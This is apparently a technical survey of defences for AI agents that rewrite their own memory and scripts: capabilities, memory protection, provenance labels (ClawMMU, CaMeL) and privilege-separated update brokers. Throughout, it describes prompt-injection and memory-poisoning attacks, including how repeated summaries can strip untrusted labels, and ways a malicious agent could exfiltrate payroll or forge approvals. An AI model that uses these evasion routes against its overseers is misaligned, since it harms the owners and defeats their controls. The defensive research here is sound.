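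However, the result is about all possible sets of rules, and Harrison and colleagues point out that someone may still be able to settle the question for a particular system. The take-grant model does so with four fixed rules:

- Take: a program with the take right over another program or object can copy any right the other has.
- Grant: a program with the grant right over another can give it any right it has itself.
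- Create: a program can create a new program or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a program can give up rights it has over something else.

With these rules, an algorithm can decide whether a right could spread, in time proportional to the size of the system. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits this result, also from 1976, to Jones, Lipton and Snyder.

seL4 uses a variant of take-grant, and Sewell and colleagues describe a cautious way to calculate the limit. Connect any two components that can pass capabilities between them, in either direction, and assume that each connected group shares all its authority. Whatever the components do, a group can't gain authority over existing objects that none of its members had. A new helper joins its creator's group and adds no authority over anything that existed before. The agent could create a thousand helpers without changing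 the answer.

Suppose the firm has one agent that makes payments and another that must approve them. If either can pass capabilities to the other, they belong to the same group, and one of them could end up with the rights to both make and approve payments. The firm can prevent this by connecting them only through a channel without the Grant right. The two groups then stay separate, however many helpers each agent creates. The payment agent can still send the approval agent a misleading message and persuade it to approve a payment, since the calculation covers only the authority each agent can obtain.

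This easy calculation may no longer work if a designer adds special rules, such as one that lets a helper install a tool after two other helpers have reviewed it. Such rules resemble the conditional commands of the 1976 model, and no general method can analyse every possible collection of them. Creating agents while the system runs also makes analysis harder. Alhindi's system fixes all the agents and their capabilities before it starts, so the owner can check them all in advance. seL4 also allows a program to create components and give them capabilities later, but Alhindi notes that the analysis then has to be updated as the system changes.

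### Capabilities inside a single process

An agent's harness may load third-party tools into its own process, where a kernel that separates processes can't keep them apart. CHERI, a set of extensions to processor designs, works within a process by replacing pointers (the memory addresses that programs use to find their data) with capabilities that the processor checks on each use.

*PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CHERI capability takes up 128 bits on a 64-bit machine. It contains an address, the limits of the memory it covers and a set of permissions. The processor also stores a separate bit that marks the capability as valid, and clears that bit if a program tampers with the capability. Except during controlled jumps between compartments, a program cannot derive a capability broader than the original. A harness could therefore give a tool access to 200 bytes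 of invoice text, and an attempt to read byte 201 would fail. Ordinary page permissions usually cover at least 4,096 bytes at a time.

Revocation is harder in CHERI than in seL4. CHERI has no central table for canceling capabilities, so the system has to search memory and the processor's registers for every copy. Most work on this concerns memory that a program has freed, where an old pointer might expose whatever the program stores there next. A system called Cornucopia quarantines freed memory, periodically searches for pointers to it, and allows its reuse only after disabling them. The old pointers still work until the search finishes.

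PICASSO gives each capability a "colour" that identifies the block of memory it came from, and the hardware has a table of valid colours. Cancelling a colour disables all its capabilities at once, wherever they are stored. The system still has to search memory for cancelled capabilities, but much less often. Gülmez and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 5% on a standard set of processor tests and 3% to 8% on database and networking software.

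Even unforgeable capabilities can leak. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) studied two operating systems adapted for CHERI. It assumed that an attacker controlled one library, a package of reusable code, confined to its own compartment inside a larger program. The hardware checks worked as designed, but the software left useful capabilities within the library's reach. Some came from the component that loads libraries, and others remained in memory that earlier code had used and not cleared. By following one capability to the next, the researchers' test library obtained a private key from the main program. A malicious agent extension could try the same attack.

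Programmers can also misunderstand the new rules. Alhindi and Hallett (*Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, 2025) asked nine people to adapt an 89-line C program to CHERI. The compiler gave two warnings. All nine dealt with the first, but only six fixed the problem behind the second, which would have caused an error when the program ran. Five expected the program to run despite the warnings, but without CHERI's protection.

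### Permitted, and still wrong

A capability doesn't show whether a particular use of it is right. In Alhindi's example, an agent with the capability to approve invoices can approve a false one, and the capability check will still pass. Likewise, the office agent's capability to write to its notes lets it record either Harlow's real account number or the thief's.

Designers can narrow the gap by offering more limited functions. The payment tool could give the agent a capability that pays only Harlow, only to the account in the register, and only up to $5,000 a day. An injected instruction could then no longer redirect the money, but it could still make the agent pay Harlow for goods that never arrived. The firm would also need a new capability for every new supplier.

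A tool that the agent writes for itself can't gain authority the agent lacked, unless someone else supplies it, but it can combine the agent's existing authority in new and harmful ways. Suppose the office agent may read the payroll, to answer staff questions, and may send email. It could write a tool that emails the payroll to an outsider every night. Each step uses a capability the agent already holds, so the theorem about authority confinement still applies.

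*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that addresses such combinations. An agent would declare its task in advance and receive only the functions that the task needs, and the system would also check where information from each source may go. Any new skills the agent developed would have to pass an admission process before it could use them. The design depends on someone writing rules that identify the dangerous combinations.

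If the owner already knows about a combination, a simpler remedy is to give the payroll to one process and the email function to another, with no channel between them. But then neither process can email employees their payslips.

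## Memory protection and the record of programs that write their own code

Capabilities limit what an agent can do to the rest of the machine, but under the seL4 theorem a component can still rewrite itself freely. Memory protection can restrict this. Engineers have long worked with programs that must write their own code while running, and they have found several ways to allow it without letting attackers do the same. But an agent can change its behaviour without changing any code, so these methods miss most of the writes that matter. ClawMMU, a 2026 design, applies a similar check to the text an agent remembers.

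### Writable or executable, but never both

The kernel sets read, write and execute permissions separately for each page of memory, usually a block of 4,096 bytes. The processor's memory management unit (MMU) checks every access. A process can ask the kernel to change a page's permissions.

In a classic attack, someone sends a program an input, such as an overlong file name, that contains machine code, and exploits a bug to make the processor run it. The rule against memory pages that are both writable and executable prevents this, because the input arrives in a writable page and the processor won't run code from there. *Exploiting and Protecting Dynamic Code Generation* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) ranks this rule among the most effective and efficient defences against software vulnerabilities.

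The rule restricts only the permissions a page has at any one moment. A process can still write code to a page and then request that the kernel switch it from writable to executable, and some programs do this for legitimate reasons.

### Compilers that write code while they run

Most web pages contain JavaScript programs. A browser could run them with an interpreter, which carries out a program's steps one by one, but interpreters are slow. Browsers therefore include a just-in-time compiler, which translates the JavaScript into machine code while the page is open. In *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code*, Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues (2011) say that even the best interpreters are likely to be half as fast as compiled code. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, also rewrites its compiled code as it collects more information about the program's data.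 When the researchers turned that feature off, V8 ran about 12 times slower.

Lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich explain that such a compiler calls mprotect, a system call that changes a page's permissions, to make its output executable. An attacker who has taken over part of the browser can make the same call. Song and colleagues showed that an attacker can also inject code into the area where the compiler stores its output, which makes the old attack possible again.

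To address this, Microsoft (2017) moved the Edge browser's compiler out of the process that displays web pages and into a separate, sandboxed process, which placed the finished machine code in the first process's memory. The kernel then prevented the first process from making its existing code pages writable, and from creating new ones unless they came from a properly signed file. Microsoft also stopped the first process from starting other processes, since those might have had weaker rules.

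This made attacks harder but did not end them. An attacker could still chain together fragments of the browser's own signed code to do something its developers never intended. At first, Edge enforced the ban on new code only on 64-bit desktop computers with compatible graphics drivers. It also dropped both that ban and the signing rule when certain incompatible extensions were present. According to The Register's *Wanna break Microsoft's Edge browser?* (2018), Google's Ivan Fratric later found an attack that exploited how the compiler worked with the new protection.

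For Native Client, Google's sandbox for running untrusted machine code in Chrome, Ansel and colleagues instead left the compiler inside the untrusted program but allowed only a small trusted component, the runtime, to write to executable memory. The compiler writes its new code as data, which cannot run, and calls the runtime to install it. The runtime copies the code to private memory before inspecting it, so that the program can't alter it afterward. If the code passes, the runtime copies it into an unused part of executable memory.

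The inspection confirms that the code can read and write only the sandbox's own data, and can jump only to approved places. Changes to installed code face stricter rules. The replacement must be the same size as the original, divide into instructions at the same points and preserve every built-in safety check. Each change therefore leaves the code as safe as before, so the guarantee holds after any number of changes.

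The sandbox slowed V8 by an average of 28% to 60%, depending on the benchmark and the type of processor. It slowed Mono, which runs C# programs, by an average of 2% on 32-bit processors and 21% on 64-bit ones. The researchers had to change less than 3% of either engine's code.

An update broker for an agent's memory would work in much the same way. But the check is easier for Native Client's runtime, because a program can tell from machine code alone whether the code stays inside the sandbox, but not from a memory entry alone whether an account number belongs to Harlow. Native Client doesn't check that kind of correctness either, and will install code that adds up an invoice wrongly as long as it stays inside the sandbox.

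### Processes that cannot change their code

*Sealing OS Processes to Improve Dependability and Security* (Hunt, Aiken and colleagues, 2006) proposed forbidding self-modification altogether. In Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research, a process loads all its code before it starts and cannot add to or alter it afterward. No other process can access its data directly, all communication goes through explicit channels, and the kernel offers ordinary programs no system call that would break these rules. Extensions to a program must run in a separate process.

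Such a process is easier to analyse, because a tool can examine all the code that will ever run in it. A publisher's signature also remains meaningful after the program starts, whereas on an ordinary system the running code may no longer match the signed file. Singularity could verify in advance that a program would stay within its own memory and then run it without hardware memory protection. This made programs that communicate a lot up to 33% faster.

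A just-in-time compiler cannot work normally under these rules. It would have to put its output in a new process, start that process and exchange messages with it.

Linux has had a more limited form of sealing since 2024, in a system call named mseal. Once a process seals part of its memory, the kernel blocks attempts to change that memory's permissions or remove it while the process runs. If the sealed pages contain read-only code, an attacker who takes over the process can't make them writable. However, mseal doesn't stop a process from writing to pages that were writable when they were sealed, or from creating executable pages elsewhere.

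### Why an agent can follow these rules and still change

The office agent's owner could apply all these protections to the harness and to the inference code, the software that does the model's arithmetic. None of that code has to change when the agent learns a supplier's new contact or edits its own instructions, so the owner can load it, make it read-only and seal it. An attacker who hijacked the agent would then find it much harder to insert machine code there.

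But the agent's behaviour also depends on its weights and on the text in its context, and the processor treats both as data. A false account number in the memory file can redirect the next payment without ever being in an executable page, so the writable-or-executable rule doesn't prevent it.

Hunt and colleagues mention in passing that programmers can still write interpreters for a sealed system. An interpreter's code never changes, yet its behaviour depends on the program it reads, which is data. Scripts an agent writes for itself usually run this way. If the office agent writes a Python script, the Python interpreter reads it as text and carries it out without needing to change any code page.

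An owner can make the weights read-only in memory as well, because ordinary use never changes them. An agent that retrains itself would instead write new weights to a file and load them the next time it started. The context can't be read-only, since the harness adds to it at every step.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that takes in new instructions during a task to a program that loads new code while running. Browsers constantly load new code, and they restrict it by source. A website can list the places its pages may load scripts from, and the browser can check that a script hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it. The browser can also isolate third-party content. An agent, however, often has no reliable record of where an instruction came from.

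### Permissions for remembered text

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to supply that record. The design treats each piece of an agent's memory somewhat like a page. It attaches a label to the text, and a reference monitor in the harness checks the label whenever the text moves or influences an action. Nobody has built the design yet, so there are no measurements of how well it works.

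Each label has four fields. Suppose that a forged invoice in Harlow's name asks for payment to the thief's account, 20489562, and the office agent summarises the invoice in its memory. The summary would have this label:

| Field | What it records | Value for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who produced the text | The office agent |
| Scope | Which tasks and sessions may use it | Only those that may use the invoice |
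| Origins | Which items it came from | The invoice |
| Authority | What the text may justify | Evidence |

Evidence is the lowest level of authority. The model may read text at this level, but the text cannot justify an action. Search results and tool outputs start here. User messages have the highest level, Policy. Intermediate levels cover things like a preferred airline or an instruction file that a teammate wrote.

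When a new item m comes from inputs x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, its authority a(m) is the lowest of theirs:

a(m) = min(a(x<sub>1</sub>), …, a(x<sub>n</sub>))

Kenneth Biba set out the low-water-mark rule in 1977 to prevent unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Under this rule, anything that draws on an untrusted source becomes untrusted too, so nobody can raise the authority of a text by having an agent rephrase it.

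Hu and colleagues also count the model as an input with the lowest authority, because an injected instruction can affect anything the model writes. The lowest authority among the inputs to model-written text is therefore always Evidence, even when the agent is summarising its owner's instructions. Only the owner can raise the text's authority, by approving it directly or in advance.

### One forged invoice, four checks

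The first check, called map, applies when outside content enters the context. The monitor labels the invoice Evidence because it arrived through the email tool. The label depends only on the source, so it would be the same even if the invoice included a statement that the finance director had approved it.

The derive check applies when the agent saves its summary. The monitor computes the label in the table, stores it with the text, and allows the write. A monitor that records only file operations can't distinguish this entry from a harmless note about Priya Shah, but ClawMMU doesn't need to at this stage. It stores both entries in memory as Evidence, and the agent may read both later.

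Three weeks later, the agent retrieves the summary to pay another Harlow invoice, and the reload check tests whether the summary's label is still valid. Every item has a revocation counter that starts at 0 and rises by 1 each time the owner revokes or corrects the item. The label records the source invoice's counter as 0. If the owner has since reported that invoice as forged, its counter is now 1, and the mismatch shows that the source was revoked. The monitor then ignores the label and treats the summary as new content.

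With the counters, the harness doesn't have to find every copy of the bad information in caches, search indexes and backups. It keeps the current counters outside the agent's saved checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint can't undo a revocation. But revocation can't reverse a payment that has already gone out, and Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem.

If nobody has noticed the forgery, the summary returns as Evidence, and the agent may well try to pay account 20489562. The authorize check then examines the payment call's arguments. The account number comes from the invoice, which lacks the authority to choose a payee, so the monitor refuses the payment unless the owner approves it.

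This check also works if the model itself is the threat. A value that the monitor can't trace gets the lowest authority, so the agent can't invent an account number and send money to it. Writing in its memory that a supplier has standing approval wouldn't help the agent either, because that line would also be Evidence. The agent could still choose the wrong supplier from those the owner has approved. Hu and colleagues protect the values in a call but not the model's decision to make the call, because any text in the context might have influenced that decision.

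The labels don't establish whether information is true, so the monitor would block a new account number that Harlow sent by email even if it were genuine. The design also depends on ensuring that the agent's file tools and scripts can't access the labels and counters.

### What similar systems have achieved in tests

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested TMA-NM, its design for labelling memories by source. The attacker tried to disguise where a text came from by getting the agent to summarise it in its own words, getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or planting several copies that seemed to confirm one another. Across eight models, these attacks succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended agent and 47% against a defence that tracked which memories were derived from which others. None succeeded against TMA-NM, and neither did any of 4,032 attempts in a separate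 test.

The zeros are largely due to the set-up. The tests assumed that every item received the correct source label on arrival, and with correct labels the rule blocks these actions whatever the model does. The effect on usefulness is more informative, as performance on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77% when the study removed the option of having two independent trusted sources confirm untrusted information. ClawMMU has no automatic way to confirm such information, so it would rely more on its owner's approvals.

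Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that is more lenient than the low-water-mark rule. It estimates how strongly each earlier memory influenced a new one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and passes on the untrusted label only if the influence exceeds a threshold. This avoids condemning a long report because of one stray sentence, but it also gives an attacker a way through. In one test, the estimated influence started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% with each successive summary. By the fifth, it was

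0.9 × 0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary lost its untrusted label and the attack succeeded. Another attack succeeded because the agent saved a memory without recording its source. Stricter settings stopped both attacks, but the setting that stopped the second also blocked a legitimate reminder directly from the user. ClawMMU has no threshold, so repeated summarising couldn't remove its labels.

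Ouyang and Hou also tested MemLineage on six banking tasks, using an agent they had set up to trust the output of its tools. The attack succeeded on all six tasks without MemLineage and on none with it. The test was small, and the agent was unusually easy to fool. With the agent's normal set-up and no defence, a milder attack succeeded in only one of six tries.

A different experiment supports ClawMMU's practice of checking each argument separately. It used 13 legitimate actions that the agent had to take with untrusted text in its context. A gate that refused every sensitive action in such a context allowed none of them. When the gate instead checked each argument separately, it allowed nine, in some cases after replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted bill. It blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

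*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate similar to the authorize check but stricter. The agent may take the name of the file to fix from an error log, but not the choice of tool or the approval for the change. The gate also requires separate authority for the decision to act, which ClawMMU's argument check does not cover. In 400 tests on programming tasks, the gate let no unauthorised action through, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks (58%).

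*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on withdrawing bad memories. In its system, a new memory is tentative until it passes a series of checks, and the agent cannot take an irreversible action while some memories are still tentative. When someone withdraws a memory, MemTX also withdraws or quarantines everything the agent is known to have derived from it. In 24 simulated refund cases on each of five models, agents using MemTX never issued a refund based on a wrong value. Agents using each of the eight comparison methods did so on at least one model.

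However, MemTX can follow only links that someone has recorded. In one set of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary without declaring the source. Every model failed every case under all nine methods, including MemTX. A harness could close this gap by treating everything in the context as a source for whatever the agent writes. But if the office agent then handled 20 invoices in one session, revoking one could invalidate notes about the other 19.

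### How much the owner would have to approve

The main drawback of ClawMMU is probably that it takes up the owner's time. The office agent could write and read notes freely, but any note the model wrote would remain Evidence until the owner approved it. Suppose the owner tells the agent Harlow's account number in a message, and the agent copies it to memory. The agent may choose a payee based on the owner's message but not on its own copy. If only the copy is available in a later session, the owner has to confirm a number they already gave the agent.

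Permissions given in advance only partly reduce the need for approval. Under ClawMMU, a standing permission, such as one to pay the rent each month, applies only if no untrusted content has entered the context from which the agent proposed the payment. An agent that pays invoices normally has to read them first, and each one counts as untrusted, so an owner with ten invoices a day could face ten requests for approval.

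Hu and colleagues plan to measure how often owners must approve an action, how often attacks succeed, and how much delay the checks add.

A register of supplier account numbers that the owner has approved would reduce the burden, but the amount still has to come from the invoice. ClawMMU requires someone to decide, for each tool, which arguments need authority and which are safe to take from any source. If the amount needs authority, the owner must approve every invoice. If the owner marks it as safe, a forged invoice can make the firm pay Harlow any sum the payment tool allows, although the money will go to Harlow's real account.

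## Privilege separation, where a second process does the writing

The labels that ClawMMU attaches to an agent's memory are useful only if the agent can't edit them. The same is true of a supplier register or a script that the owner has approved. Under privilege separation, a second process makes any changes to these, and the agent can send it requests but can't control it. Engineers have long used this arrangement in ordinary software. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, is a well-documented example.

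### How OpenSSH splits a login in two

A server that accepts remote logins has to check passwords, prove its own identity with a secret key and start a session as whichever user logs in. On Unix, these jobs require the rights of the superuser, an account with almost no restrictions. OpenSSH used to run all its code for a connection with those rights, including the code that handled data from people who hadn't logged in yet. A bug in any of that code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

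*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes dividing the program into two processes for each connection. The monitor keeps the superuser's rights, and an unprivileged worker handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, the worker runs under a user ID that nothing else needs, and its entire file system is one empty directory where it can't create files.

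The worker sends the monitor a request whenever it needs something privileged. To prove the server's identity, for example, it submits a short digest of the connection's opening messages and receives a signature. No request returns the secret key. To check a password, the worker submits it, and the monitor returns only whether the login succeeded. The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed, accepts only requests that are valid at that stage, and shuts down if it receives any other.

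After a successful login, the monitor starts a new worker with the user's rights. The new worker still can't create a terminal session, so the monitor opens one and passes it to the worker, much as a program on a capability system passes on a capability.

The split removed special privileges from 75% of OpenSSH's own code, or 67.7% of the code when outside libraries are included. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error.

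They then examined five bugs that had let attackers become superuser, three of them without logging in. The split would have kept the attacker from gaining the superuser's rights in all five cases. One bug was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Some of the bugs were unknown when the team built the split, and containing those is better evidence than containing bugs the designers already had in mind. Privilege separation is now mandatory in OpenSSH, according to the project's documentation.

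An attacker who controls the worker can still send the monitor malformed requests to look for a bug in it, or use up the machine's resources. After login, the attacker can also do anything the logged-in user is allowed to do. An office agent that works with its owner's rights has similar access from the start.

### A new script goes through the broker

Some agents lack even this much separation. Niu and colleagues tested malicious plugins, which run inside the agent's own process, on OpenClaw-type platforms. On platforms without added protections, the plugin attacks succeeded every time with all five models tested. With GPT-5.4, a hardened platform reduced the overall attack success rate from 70% to 22%, partly by removing the feature that loads such plugins.

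An update broker would do for an agent what the monitor does for OpenSSH. Suppose Harlow changes the layout of its invoices, and the office agent rewrites its script for extracting totals. The broker could handle the new version like this:

1. The agent saves the script in a drafts folder and requests its installation. It can't write to the folder that the harness runs scripts from, because the broker's principal owns that folder and every folder above it.
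2. The broker copies the draft to its own storage, so that the agent can't swap it later, and checks its form. It might require a single Python file, under a certain size, that replaces a script on an approved list.
3. The broker checks the origin. The harness, not the agent, records what the agent had read when it wrote the script. Here, that includes an invoice from outside the firm.
4. The broker checks the scope. This script needs to read one invoice and return one number, so the broker refuses it if it requires network access.
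5. The owner or a fixed rule decides. The broker could show the owner what has changed and run both versions on last month's invoices, listing any totals that differ.
6. The broker installs exactly the copy that the owner approved, with a version number, and keeps the old version in case the owner wants it back.

The approval also has to cover whatever the script loads. If the script reads its layout rules from the agent's notes, the agent can change what the script does without going back to the broker.

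The gate that Santos-Grueiro built for programming agents is close to such a broker. The model only proposes an action, which the gate turns into a fixed record, and every permission is tied to that record. A change to a file needs authorisation for its exact effect, and the permission can be used only once, so the agent can't get approval for one patch and apply another. But a separate validator has to decide which effects are acceptable, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that an authorised patch will be a good one. Similarly, the broker can guarantee that the harness runs the script the owner approved, but not that the owner should have approved it.

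### CaMeL separates the planner from the reader

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the same idea to the model's own work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns values from it but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a policy before each tool call.

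If the owner asks the office agent to pay today's Harlow invoice, the program might find the email, have the quarantined model extract the total, look up Harlow's account in the register and make the payment. The planner never reads the invoice, so nothing written there can add a second payment. Text in the invoice could still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong total. If the program also took the account number from the invoice, only a policy that refuses account numbers from emails could stop the payment.

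In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how often each part of the defence, the plan and the policy, matters. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. They paired user tasks with attacks, and in about two-thirds of the pairs (97 of 144), the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, the plan could also serve the attacker, so the defence depended on the policy.

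CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but agents complete fewer tasks with it. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. *AgentSys* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o mini, an older model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer ones on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each cell shows the rate without CaMeL and then with it:

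| Study | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 | 16.7% → 0.1% | 59.4% → 24.9% |
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and in a large competition where people adapted their attacks, some worked on every leading model included.

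Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from having to write a program. In 68% of cases in Xu and colleagues' test, CaMeL with one small model failed to produce a program that would run. Repeated attempts helped raise CaMeL's average use to 93,700 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per case, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Stronger models write better programs, but they still have to plan before they have read anything. If Harlow's invoice mentions a credit note, an ordinary agent can look for it, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes that step.

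The policies themselves also prevent models from completing some tasks, and stronger models may not reduce this loss. When Garby and colleagues switched the policies on, GPT-5.2 completed 18 of 48 runs instead of 32, and MiMo-v2.5 completed 18 instead of 34. Garby and colleagues blame restrictions so strict that they make many tasks impossible. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies, so GPT-5.5's loss of 13 points doesn't include the tasks that policies would block.

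The separation can also fail where one agent instructs another. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, where every agent ran CaMeL, a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and told a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database became part of that message. The second agent treated the message as its user's request, and its planner added a step that emailed the details to an outsider. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attacks succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

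An agent's memory could create the same problem between sessions. If the office agent summarises an invoice on Monday and its planner reads that summary on Tuesday, text from the invoice has reached the planner. CaMeL would protect an agent with a memory only if the agent's notes went to the quarantined model or carried reliable labels. Tracking can also fail in small ways. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer text.

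### Who decides whether a change is good

The broker can mechanically check the new script's form, origin and scope, but a fixed rule, a person or another model still has to decide whether to accept what the script does.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, requires the model to list all its writes before it reads any data. Ordinary code then allows a write only if every detail that determines whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears exactly in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the models completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL. But the rule is narrow, so CapLite asks an owner who types "pay today's invoice" to confirm the payment, unless the request also includes Harlow's account number and the amount.

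People can handle cases that no rule anticipated. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a set of strict rules on AgentDojo. The rate of completed tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of those actions. A simulated person doesn't get tired, however, and Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that frequent permission prompts cause alert fatigue. They add that such prompts assume the user understands what a given command will do. Christodorescu and colleagues count a person as a weak link in two of the 11 real attacks they review.

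A model could read every script the agent proposes, at any hour. But the model would then be part of the trusted computing base, and Christodorescu and colleagues object that this makes the base probabilistic. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and they suspect that provable defences may be impossible on such a base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, has this weakness because it uses language models to filter what an agent reads and to approve what it does. The paper concedes that these models are inside the trusted computing base and that their resistance to attack in this role is unknown.

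Xu and colleagues' results support the objection. They tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes a policy that ordinary code then enforces. Attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. Within one family of models, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more readily and the policies they wrote didn't offset this. If the agent itself is the threat, a judge built on the same model would be an especially poor choice, since both could have the same fault.

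One reply is to keep models out of the trusted part. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design in which no model's output can have an effect outside the system until it passes a deterministic check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper by Christodorescu's group, also recommends hardening the system around unreliable parts, for example by separating instructions from data. A fixed rule about where data came from fits this approach because the broker can apply it without judging what the data means. It can check whether the owner typed an account number, for instance, without understanding what the number is for.

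But such a rule doesn't protect a user who tells the agent to follow instructions someone else wrote. Garby and colleagues built an agent with a formally verified interpreter, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent did what its user asked. A rule strict enough to stop these attacks would also block every honest request to make a payment as instructed in a file.

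A rule on origin also helps little with free text. CapLite doesn't restrict the body of a message, for instance, and most of what an agent writes to its self-state is free text too. When an owner requests a script for Harlow's new layout, a model writes it after reading a supplier's invoice. The origin record would show this for any useful version, so a good script and a bad one can have the same record. *Agent Operating Systems* accepts that some decisions about meaning may need a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. The system then enforces the classifier's verdict reliably, but an attacker who can fool the classifier doesn't need to defeat the enforcement.

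### Limiting a script that nobody can fully judge

A broker can limit the damage a script could do even if it can't tell whether the script is safe. *Sandlock* lets a developer divide a task into stages, each in its own sandbox, and connect them with pipes, which carry one program's output to the next. The office agent's new script could run in a stage that can read one invoice but has no network access. The payment tool would run in another stage and receive only the total. The tool should reject anything but a number, because the script controls what goes into the pipe.

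Sandlock has the Linux kernel enforce every rule the developer can fix in advance, such as which folders a stage may read. A small supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which web address it tries to reach. Sandlock can also capture a stage's file writes instead of applying them, so the broker can inspect them and then commit or discard them. These protections depend on the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's harness working correctly.

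The sandbox adds about five milliseconds each time a program starts, which made it 44 times faster than Docker, a common way to isolate programs, on the developers' machine. The database Redis ran at its normal speed inside the sandbox. As with OpenSSH, the extra process adds very little overhead. CaMeL's much larger overhead comes from restricting what may pass between its parts.

Sandlock's limits don't reveal what a tool is designed to do. Adam and colleagues propose a way to find this out for third-party tools. Their examples include a tool that claims only to write a file but also records how much the user wrote. Their system analyses a tool's code to list every effect it could have, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, and the analysis checks that every effect has one. With each call, software on the user's side sends the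 rules for that task, such as the one folder the tool may write to. In a preliminary test on one real tool server, the analysis correctly verified the sandboxes and found effects that lacked one.

Someone else has to supply the policy that the system enforces, and the user also needs proof that a remote server is running the code that the system analysed. The office agent's scripts run on the firm's own machine, so the broker could analyse the exact copy it is about to install. The broker would then find a hidden network connection even if the agent's description didn't mention one, but it wouldn't find that the script adds 3% to every Harlow invoice, because the script is allowed to return a total.

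## Write-once configuration, tested on an agent's own files

An update broker is useful only if the agent cannot write to the same files directly. The broker's own rules need protection too, because an agent that could edit them could get any script approved. The obvious precaution is to lock these files before the agent starts. Operating systems offer several kinds of lock, which differ mostly in who can remove them and when. Chen and colleagues tested some of these locks on an agent's self-state, along with software that detects harmful changes and backups that reverse them.

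### Six kinds of lock

The simplest lock removes write permission from a file. The file's owner can restore that permission, so this does little if the agent's principal owns the file. Even if the superuser owns it, an agent that can write to the folder can still delete or replace the file, because Linux treats both as changes to the folder.

The immutable flag closes that gap. According to the Linux manual page *chattr(1)*, no program can modify, delete, rename or link to a file that has the flag, or open it for writing. The flag also protects most of the file's metadata, such as its permissions.

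AppArmor restricts programs instead of files. An administrator writes a profile that lists which files a program may use and how, and the kernel enforces it. This works only if the kernel is sound, and *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) describes flaws dating from 2017 that let ordinary users manipulate the profiles.

Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, lets a process restrict itself. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that the process can add restrictions later but never remove them, and that every process it starts inherits them. A launcher can therefore restrict itself before starting the agent, and the same rules will apply to the agent and any script it runs.

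Landlock has several gaps that matter for an agent. Its rules don't cover files that the process opened before the rules took effect. Permission to write to a folder extends to everything inside it, so the owner should keep locked files outside any folder the agent can write to. Landlock also can't yet stop a process from changing a file's permissions. Older kernels support fewer restrictions, and Salaün recommends enforcing whichever ones the kernel supports. In the earliest versions of Landlock, a process could empty a file even if the rules stopped it from writing to that file. *Sandlock*, which relies on Landlock, won't run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs.

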